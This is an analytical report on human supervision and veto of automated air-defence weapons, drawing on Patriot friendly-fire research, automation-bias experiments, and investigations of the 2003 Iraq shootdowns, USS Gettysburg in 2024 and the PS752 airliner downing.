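An operator who can destroy an interceptor in flight has some time after launch to stop the engagement. Suppose the interceptor averages 900 m/s and is launched at the last permissible moment, when the fast missile is 13.5 kilometres away. The two close at 1,800 m/s and meet after 7.5 seconds, so the operator has at most that long to destroy the interceptor. But by then it is too late to launch a replacement, so an operator who destroys the interceptor by mistake loses the ship's last chance of intercepting the missile with that weapon.

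Misclassifying an aircraft as a missile can shorten the time an operator has to check the classification. An aircraft at high altitude is often visible to radar for minutes, but if the system has classified it as a missile, the crew has only as long to decide as it would for a missile. Hawley reports that the decision time was less than 10 seconds when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had misclassified in this way.

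### What Hawley found among Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain why Patriot crews had shot down two allied aircraft the year before. Vane described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the laboratory read the investigation reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train and operate.

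Boredom was a large part of the problem. Sustained attention is hard mental work, and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to keep it up for long when nothing unusual is happening. Automation gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and a long run of successes makes checking seem unnecessary. The U.S. Army also allows one person to handle both identification and fire control in light or moderate combat, so fewer people may be watching in the quieter periods, when attention is most likely to lapse.

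An operator who has been watching passively also has to work out what is happening before intervening. Hawley calls such operators "out of the loop". They detect problems later and take longer to regain control than people who have been running the process themselves, and a crew with 6 seconds has no time to catch up. Over months, passive operators may lose the skills they would need to intervene.

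Training made matters worse. According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, but training and procedures did not reflect this. Patriot's organisational culture instead emphasised "trusting the system without question". Army investigators criticised the training for relying on "rote drills", in which crews practised fixed routines and passed by completing them. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion positions. Hawley therefore warned against putting too much blame on operators who had largely done what the Army had taught them.

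These findings come from a case study of two accidents with no comparison group, so they cannot show how much each cause contributed. Hawley was also not neutral, because he had argued against the automatic mode for years. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported similar conclusions a month after his team did. It recommended moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

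By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic. He wrote that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He placed current weapons in a "dangerous middle ground", where the automation is not reliable enough to be left alone but works well enough that its supervisors are poorly prepared to take over when it fails. The Pentagon had long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and in his experience officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console.

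### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, which psychologists were already studying in the 1990s, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm, and under a veto rule doing nothing lets the shot go ahead.

Much of the older evidence of automation bias comes from people with little reason to check the machine's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI systems that explain their output, counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where specialists did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker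 or absent. That is encouraging for trained air defence crews, though an operator with 6 seconds has less time to check than an expert who can study a case at leisure.

The two experiments closest to air defence used the same aircraft identification task. The first, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds, with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds an adviser offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it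 as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. These eight combinations and a control without advice made nine conditions.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator more vulnerable to automation bias than no introduction. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, in 2022, and did not follow anyone through a course.

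In May 2025 the same task was given to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice | 14% | 23% |
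| AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was closer to what was warranted. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's possible benefits but less likely to believe it is more accurate than people.

The difference in changed answers does not measure bias by itself, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The cadets were also much better at the task. With two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Some of the difference may come from skill at recognising aircraft. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training explains the result.

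The task also differs from working at a Patriot console. Participants gave their own answer before they received advice, whereas a Patriot crew may see the computer's classification first. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, which is too short to test whether people stay alert for hours. The advice was also often wrong, and an earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. As a defensive system improves, its operators may therefore see fewer mistakes but miss a larger share of them.

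People can also err by rejecting a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion, so an operator who distrusts the system on principle is not a safeguard. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though, they say, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly.

### Would more training or better displays make a veto effective?

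The Army tried part of this remedy after the 2003 accidents, when it developed new Patriot software and added a fire coordination centre to the battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The new centre was meant to give more people a better picture of the air battle than two operators in a van could have. According to Hawley, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still far too common in the operational test.

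The test was not a fair trial of the whole proposal, because the unit had completed its scheduled training events without reaching the required level of performance. Hawley's team warned that this would make the new equipment hard to judge. The result does suggest that a better command post cannot make up for a poorly prepared crew. Army evaluators concluded that operating the upgraded system required more than the current training standard provided.

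Later training came closer to what Hawley had recommended. Crews practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer, and that the Army still moved people out of these jobs before they became truly proficient. Crews kept making similar mistakes in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The extreme situations in which an operator's intervention matters most are also the hardest to train for in a simulator.

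The Army had not provided the kind of training Hawley wanted, so this evidence doesn't show that good training would fail. He points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as organisations that stay reliable in dangerous and unpredictable conditions. They rely on constant wariness, and some have had to build a separate culture that puts them at odds with their parent organisation. Longer courses alone would not achieve the same reliability if the Army kept transferring operators as soon as they became good at the job.

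A more vigilant crew could also stop too many correct shots. Suppose a crew vetoes 90% of mistaken engagements and 5% of correct ones. If one engagement in 100 is a mistake, the crew prevents an average of 0.9 mistaken shots and blocks about five correct ones per 100 engagements. In the 2003 war, two of the 11 American Patriot engagements hit allied aircraft. Over those 11 engagements, the same crew would on average have prevented 1.8 mistaken shots and blocked about 0.5 correct ones. A veto is therefore most useful when the system is unreliable. With a very reliable system, the veto's value depends on how the harm from a mistaken shot compares with the harm from a missile that gets through.

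Replacing the veto with a requirement for approval would still leave the operator needing good judgement, and it would give no protection if the operator approved whatever the system recommended. The US delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons, whom Firlej and Taeihagh quote, observed that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little or no judgement.

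Training and displays can help most in engagements that leave time to think, such as those against aircraft that the system has correctly classified as aircraft. A display that showed the reasons for a classification and its certainty could help a skilled operator find a mistake, especially if the operator had independent information from a radio call or another radar. To find out whether this worked, testers would have to insert false tracks without warning, after hours of routine watch, and count both the mistaken shots that crews stopped and the real threats they let through.

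In the fast-missile example, the operator has 6 seconds, and neither training nor a better display can extend that to a minute. Human control over the engagement depends mostly on the mode and settings chosen before the missile appears.

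## What happened when automated defences hit the wrong target?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto his jet. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so any aircraft that a battery tracked was almost certainly friendly. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed the system's performance for the Pentagon. It was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Before each shootdown, the system misclassified the aircraft as a type of missile that the battery was allowed to engage.

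### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A British board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004).

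The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Patriot recognises such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria in its computer were very broad because they covered the many types in service around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

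The crew queried the track by IFF and got no answer. According to the board, the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the airmen did not know about, most probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form of IFF, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board believed this made the accident more likely.

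A fuller picture of the airspace might also have saved the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This isolation may have been one reason the codes were missing. The board thought a crew with access to the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

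The British board put the time the crew had at about one minute and Hawley at less than 10 seconds, and neither explains when the count begins. With a minute, the crew could have waited a little, and the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but with less than 10 seconds, waiting would have put their lives at risk if the symbol was right. Their training favoured firing in either case, because it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

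The board's summary does not specify the battery's operating mode, but it describes the crew as deciding to engage and launching the missile, so they probably fired it themselves rather than letting the system fire automatically. The crew acted on their own authority, under rules of engagement that allowed the battery to defend itself. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing procedures. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

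That outcome seems fair to the crew, but the limits they worked under were still a problem. Patriot had no role against aircraft, but this did not protect an aircraft that the computer had classified as a missile. The British board listed the rules of engagement among the causes because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence on a misclassified friendly aircraft. The Tornado was also following the published procedure for returning to base, which might have sent it by another route if it had taken account of the Patriot batteries' positions.

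### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March, a day after a Patriot crew mistook a friendly jet for an anti-radiation missile, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, Central Command said in a statement carried by Fox News, which reported no American casualties. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot thought the battery was an enemy one.

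The battery's console may have been unattended. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), an item on a military news site, reports that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. The Defense Science Board's summary does not mention this, so the claim warrants caution. If it is true, nobody was there to check the track or veto a launch, even though operators are supposed to supervise automatic mode.

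The Patriot battery did not fire, so nobody approved a shot, and it is not certain that it would have fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for a launch, but a radar can track an aircraft without a launch following. The pilot could not safely wait to find out. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that the pilot had done the right thing and might have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one.

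Other aircrews in the same position had held their fire. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that "more than a few" of these crews had manoeuvred hard, released chaff (a cloud of material that confuses radar) and called the airborne control planes to get a Patriot to break its lock. A battery that often tracks friendly aircraft as targets can be dangerous before it launches anything, because their crews also have a right of self-defence.

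### The US Navy F/A-18

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery near Karbala launched two missiles at a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's explanation. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and decided it was heading for them. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

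This agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the crews were using the same kind of equipment and hearing one another's reports, so their three judgements were not independent. Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile. One possible explanation is that, as Hawley believed, the missile track corresponded to no real object and an interceptor then found the jet by itself. John Pike of the research group GlobalSecurity.org suggested a related explanation, that several radars were each reporting separate tracks and the computer failed to process them correctly.

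Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004) gives a more detailed account of the launch. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left the battery before the shootdown, so this part of the account relies on unnamed sources. They said the display showed a ballistic missile, launched from inside Iraq and due to land on the battery. An officer in the battalion's command centre ordered the crew to bring their launchers to "operate", and that order started an automated sequence that launched two missiles.

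Central Command's wording fits this account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes it as saying that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and that two interceptors were then launched, in violation of the proper procedures for obtaining that status. The published summary gave no more detail, so it is unclear whether the officer meant to order a shot or only to get the launchers ready. If the officer meant only to get them ready, the missiles were launched without anyone separately deciding to fire.

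Pressing one tab on the console would have shown the crew whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery faced almost the same choice when the other F/A-18, flown by White's fellow pilot, also appeared on its display as a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the pilot got home. They had more time because they were further from the front. The next day, the display at the battery near Karbala that had shot White down showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire.

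The battalion had earlier warning signs. Before the invasion, Riggs watched its soldiers prepare for what they thought was an incoming ballistic missile, until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The object was a Navy F/A-18. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, and that nobody had passed this on to Patriot units in Kuwait. Crews could not practise with false tracks because Raytheon's training device could not reproduce them.

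Investigators had little evidence because none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its summary and decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### Nine missiles and two aircraft

Patriot crews also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused any damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. The Board acknowledged that the missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

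Sceptics had reason to ask for such evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army first said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then reduced its claim to 24. A congressional study found good evidence for four at most. The Board's use of other sensors makes the 2003 figures more credible, though its full report is classified.

Of the 11 American Patriot engagements, nine were against missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18% that Hawley calls unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. The 18% would matter more to an officer looking at a missile symbol than to a pilot deciding whether to fly near a battery, who would care more about the rate per sortie.

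The two figures differ so much because real missiles were rare. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about as many false alarms as there were real missiles. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone eventually.

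#### What the Board found wrong

The Board identified three shortfalls, two of which involved more than the Patriot system. Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed this, and the Board was puzzled that there had never been enough support for a lasting fix. It recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

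The Board also found that Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar planes lacked the links and software to exchange data routinely and agree on which track was which, although commanders tended to assume that they did both. It found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The Tornado case supports this finding, but the F/A-18 case complicates it because the crews there were in contact and passed a mistake along.

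The remaining shortfall concerned how the Army operated Patriot. The Board described the protocol as "largely automatic". Such a protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile.

The Board recommended giving operators more control and restricting automatic operation, but it did not recommend a ban. It expected later wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, so crews would still need to fire quickly at some targets while taking more care over others. During the war, Coyle had suggested a simpler restriction, that Patriot's rules of engagement should be much tighter if it could not tell a missile from an aircraft.

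Hawley traces the accidents further back, to how the Army had tested the system. Testers assumed that operators would compensate for its known misclassifications, but never checked whether they could. When tests revealed problems with human performance, officials tended to call them training issues to fix later, and usually nobody fixed them. Even after the accidents, Hawley writes, when the Army sought approval to release the software meant to correct the failings of 2003, it largely ignored the human problems that had reappeared in its tests.

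### Two accidents with guns

#### USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri with its Phalanx gun. The Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* places the incident during an Iraqi missile attack, in which a British destroyer shot down the incoming missile and the Missouri released chaff as a decoy. The Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun "malfunctioned" and fired a short burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that about four rounds struck the ship. One went through a thin metal wall into an empty guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

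TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* gives a different account, in which the accident came later in the day, after a false alarm. Another British destroyer had seen smoke from a burning oil well and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The Missouri released chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and the Phalanx locked onto it.

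The accounts agree that the gun was in automatic mode and fired at chaff, but the cause is less certain. The Pentagon's version comes from a study of exposure to depleted uranium ammunition, for which there was little reason to examine the gun's computer. Drifting chaff should be too slow to pass Phalanx's minimum-speed test, which supports the Pentagon's description of a malfunction, but a minimum speed set too low could also have let the gun fire. Either way, nobody approved the burst. A setting that kept the gun from firing towards the Missouri would have prevented the damage, but it would have left that side less protected.

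#### Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during live firing at the Lohatla training centre. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. The defence minister described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired 15 to 20 rounds along the row in less than a second.

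The gun was in manual mode, so it was not choosing its own targets, although early speculation included a software fault. In manual mode, the crew aim the gun and then clamp the barrel in position. The alternative is electric mode, in which the barrel moves freely within safety boundaries stored in a computer.

A military board of inquiry found a mechanical cause. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type turned out to have sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure or explained how to maintain the pin.

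*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence. He said the evidence suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, physical blocks that would have cut the gun's power and kept it from turning beyond its permitted arc. Outsiders cannot easily settle the point, because the defence force did not publish the full report when it was finished. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* records an opposition politician's demand for its release.

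The case is relevant to override, though it is a poor example of a machine making a bad decision. A crew cannot stop a burst that lasts less than a second, whatever mode the gun is in, so any limit on where the gun may point has to work without the crew intervening.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg was responsible for defending the carrier's group against air attack. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. According to Air Force Times, the investigators concluded that the accident was entirely avoidable.

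The ship had had equipment trouble for weeks. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, kept failing and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was also unreliable. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had just taken over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew controls the ship in combat, and did not know about the IFF fault. The returning jets therefore appeared as unknown contacts, though "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly.

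Other sources of information were also weak. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and that the radar plane overhead was also having problems. Some of the crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The carrier's jets had attacked positions held by the Houthis, a Yemeni group, that day. The Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected, so the crew had good reason to expect more.

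The two ships' crews were also barely familiar with how each other worked. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. Its crew had taken no part in planning the strikes on the day of the accident, and the plan for defending the group had not reached every unit involved.

#### The shots and the missing order

The Gettysburg's crew mistook an F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it. The jet's two crew members watched the missile climb, thought at first that it was meant for a drone, and ejected when it turned towards them. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at another F/A-18, whose pilot accelerated away. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and exploded in the water. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Rescuers later recovered both crew members who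 had ejected.

The Washington Times reports that the second missile "deactivated before impact", but the airmen described its motor burning out, and the other accounts do not mention an order to destroy it. If somebody on the ship had deactivated it, this would be a rare example of an operator overriding a missile in flight.

The carrier group's staff noticed the mistake quickly. At 11.25 p.m. a military lawyer saw friendly markings on what others had identified as a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost the next five minutes, the battle watch captain, who supervised operations for the group, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ reports that the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so some people evidently tried to stop the shooting.

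An order to hold fire within the first few seconds might have prevented the second launch. After about a minute, an order could no longer have helped the first two jets, but it would still have protected the third. The delay was therefore a serious failure of supervision, but it did not cause the first shot.

#### The finding against the captain

The investigators held the Gettysburg's commanding officer responsible for the decision to fire, which they judged wrong on the information available to him and "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation, which his team had been unable to correct, and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) refers to a "lack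 of forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates failing to challenge a superior's mistake.

Captain Justin Hodges left command in January 2025, but it is unclear whether the Navy removed him as a punishment. Air Force Times and TWZ report that the Navy relieved him, which in naval usage can mean either a dismissal or an ordinary handover. The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. Fleet Forces Command's statement gives some support to an ordinary handover, because the command said that the Truman's own captain lost his command through a "loss of confidence" after a collision two months later, but said nothing similar about Hodges.

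The Navy blacked out the names of those responsible and any penalties. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" and that he felt no obligation to publish the results. The public therefore cannot tell whether the watch captain who gave no order, or anyone who had left the IFF unrepaired, faced any consequence. Investigators found that airmen in the squadron were upset at an apparent lack of accountability, and some of their accounts of the shootdown reached social media.

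Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, did accept blame in public, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the carrier group. The Navy also found that the IFF problem affected ships other than cruisers. Since the accident, it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has introduced 15 training initiatives.

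### Machine, crew or command?

Each accident had several causes, so choosing a decisive one involves some judgement. In the table, "machine" means equipment did not work as designed, "crew" means a mistake by the people operating the weapon, and "command" means a bad order, setting or plan from anyone above them, including a ship's captain.

| Case | Mode | Who approved the shot | Decisive error |
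|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Not published; the crew launched | The battery's crew | Command: criteria and rules that were too broad |
| F-16, 2003 | Reportedly automatic and unattended | The F-16's pilot; the Patriot did not fire | Unclear |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, with launchers on standby | The battalion's command centre | Command: launchers made ready before anyone checked the speed |
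| USS Missouri, 1991 | Automatic | Nobody | Machine, if the Pentagon is right about a malfunction |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Manual | The gun's crew, at other targets | Machine: a broken turning mechanism |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Not published; the captain decided | The commanding officer | Command: a decision to fire on a false picture |

A piloted Kuwaiti fighter reportedly shot down the three F-15Es that the United States lost over Kuwait in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, so those losses do not belong in this comparison.

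The entry for the Tornado is the most debatable. Its IFF was broken, which is a machine error, and a more sceptical crew might have waited. But equipment fails in every war, and the crew followed their rules and training. The people who set the criteria had far longer than a minute to think, and could have allowed for a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

Human approval did not prevent the deaths in the Tornado or the loss of the Gettysburg's first target. In both cases, the person who decided to fire was relying on the same faulty information as the machine. Requiring human consent helps only if the person giving it has another way to discover a mistake. The officers who spared the second F/A-18 in 2003 had the flight data and enough time to read it.

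Investigators reported a breach of launch procedures in the shot at White's F/A-18, and a senior Navy officer quoted by TWZ said procedures were not followed on the Gettysburg either. But a command centre ordered the launch at White's jet, and the Gettysburg's captain decided to fire on the returning jets. These shots, like the one at the Tornado, were mistakes by people who had, or reasonably believed they had, the authority to fire. The loss of Flight PS752 in 2020 was different because an Iranian crew shot down the airliner without the permission it needed.

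## What happened when an Iranian crew fired without permission?

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752), a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. Three days later Iran's armed forces admitted the shootdown and blamed human error. The Islamic Republic of Iran's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025), an appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), repeats that the military mistook the airliner for a hostile target and fired two missiles "without obtaining authorisation".

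The crew belonged to the Revolutionary Guards and operated a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles and can hit targets up to about 12 kilometres away. The Canadian government's Forensic Team wrote in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that a Tor-M1 by itself cannot easily distinguish an airliner from a military aircraft or a cruise missile. Armed forces therefore usually link it to a wider network with a better picture of civilian traffic.

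### From the misaligned launcher to the second missile

Iran was expecting an attack that night. The United States had killed General Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian commander, on 3 January, and early on 8 January Iran fired missiles at an Iraqi base that housed US forces in retaliation. It then put its air defences on higher alert. Most of the times below, in Tehran time, come from *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2021), by Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (AAIB). The time of the request to clear the flight comes from the aviation news site FlightGlobal, which drew on Iran's interim report of July 2020.

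| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | Iran begins its missile attack on the base in Iraq |
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher about 100 metres and fails to realign it with north |
| 05:53 | Air traffic control asks the air defence coordination centre to clear PS752, and the centre later agrees |
| 06:07 | The launcher goes from standby into operation |
| 06:12 | PS752 takes off |
| About 06:14 | The operator detects an object |
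| 06:14:19 | The operator reports it, but the message does not reach the coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a detonation |
| 06:15:09 | The crew fires the second missile |
| 06:15:22 | The launcher loses contact with the second missile and then reports a failed strike |

The alignment error made every object appear about 105 degrees clockwise from its true direction. (The interim report gave 107 degrees, and the bearings in the final report still differ by 107.) PS752 was southeast of the launcher, flying northwest on a normal departure route. The operator's display showed it as an object to the southwest, flying northeast towards the launcher. Iran expected any American strike to come from the west, so the error made the flight look like the start of one.

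Iran's judiciary says the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, according to IMNA's *Iran's Supreme Court condemns ten military personnel to prison*. Cruise missiles usually fly low, while PS752 was at nearly 8,000 feet and climbing, so its altitude should have raised doubts if the operator checked it. The Forensic Team complained that Iran had not disclosed what the operator did to find out whether the object was civilian.

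The operator waited 20 seconds for an answer before firing. After the first missile exploded, the radar was still tracking the target, so the crew fired again. The Forensic Team calls this "shoot-look-shoot", but in the 13 seconds between the explosion and the second launch, the crew seems only to have checked whether the target had survived. There is no sign that anyone reconsidered what it was. The interim report suggested that the first missile had done the damage and the second had missed. The pilots were still trying to control the aircraft when the cockpit recorder stopped, 19 seconds after the explosion. FlightGlobal reports that the burning airliner stayed in the air for nearly three and a half minutes after the first strike.

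### A rule that only the crew could enforce

FlightGlobal quotes the interim report as stating that Iranian operators who cannot reach the coordination centre and receive no fire command "are not authorised to fire". Binnie, in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, describes a standing order to hold fire unless the centre authorises an engagement. Crews therefore need headquarters' consent to fire, and a lost connection counts as a refusal. The US Army's rule for units that lose all contact is less strict, since it still lets their commanders order fire. As quoted, the Iranian rule also makes no exception for unit self-defence.

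The rule was clear, but it existed only as an order to people. The crew fired without a command from the centre, so the launcher evidently did not need one. By Iran's account, a person judged the object to be a threat and decided to fire, with no automatic mode involved. A machine would not necessarily have chosen better, because a Tor-M1 selecting its own targets would have used the same false direction and might not have waited 20 seconds for an answer. Following the rule would have saved the airliner, whether a person or a device enforced it.

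One disaster is not enough to establish an error rate, and Iran has not indicated whether other crews lost contact that night and held their fire. The known cases of unauthorised fire are likely to overrepresent mistakes, because a crew that destroyed a real cruise missile without permission would probably have attracted much less scrutiny. PS752 shows how many people a single breach can kill, but not whether crews in general do more harm by firing without permission or by waiting for it.

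### What the coordination centre knew

The coordination centre had information that could have been used to correct the operator's mistake. It had cleared PS752 minutes earlier, and Binnie suggests that the centre might have realised the launcher was misaligned if the message had arrived. According to Iran's AAIB, the military also had the flight plan, and a civil-military centre in Tehran was receiving the civilian radar picture, which included PS752.

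An alignment error changes an object's apparent direction but not its distance, speed or height. An officer who looked for the reported object southwest of the launcher would probably have found nothing, and could have noticed an airliner to the southeast that matched it in all three.

The officer might still have missed the match in the few seconds available. An empty patch of radar screen can also mean that a missile is flying too low for the radar to detect. In 2003, a Patriot command centre accepted a battery's false report and passed it on. The Forensic Team's *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, adds that Iran has not shown whether the civilian flight data ever reached the launcher or the command directly above it. But even without identifying the aircraft, the officer could have saved it under Iran's rule by withholding the order to fire, provided that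 the crew obeyed.

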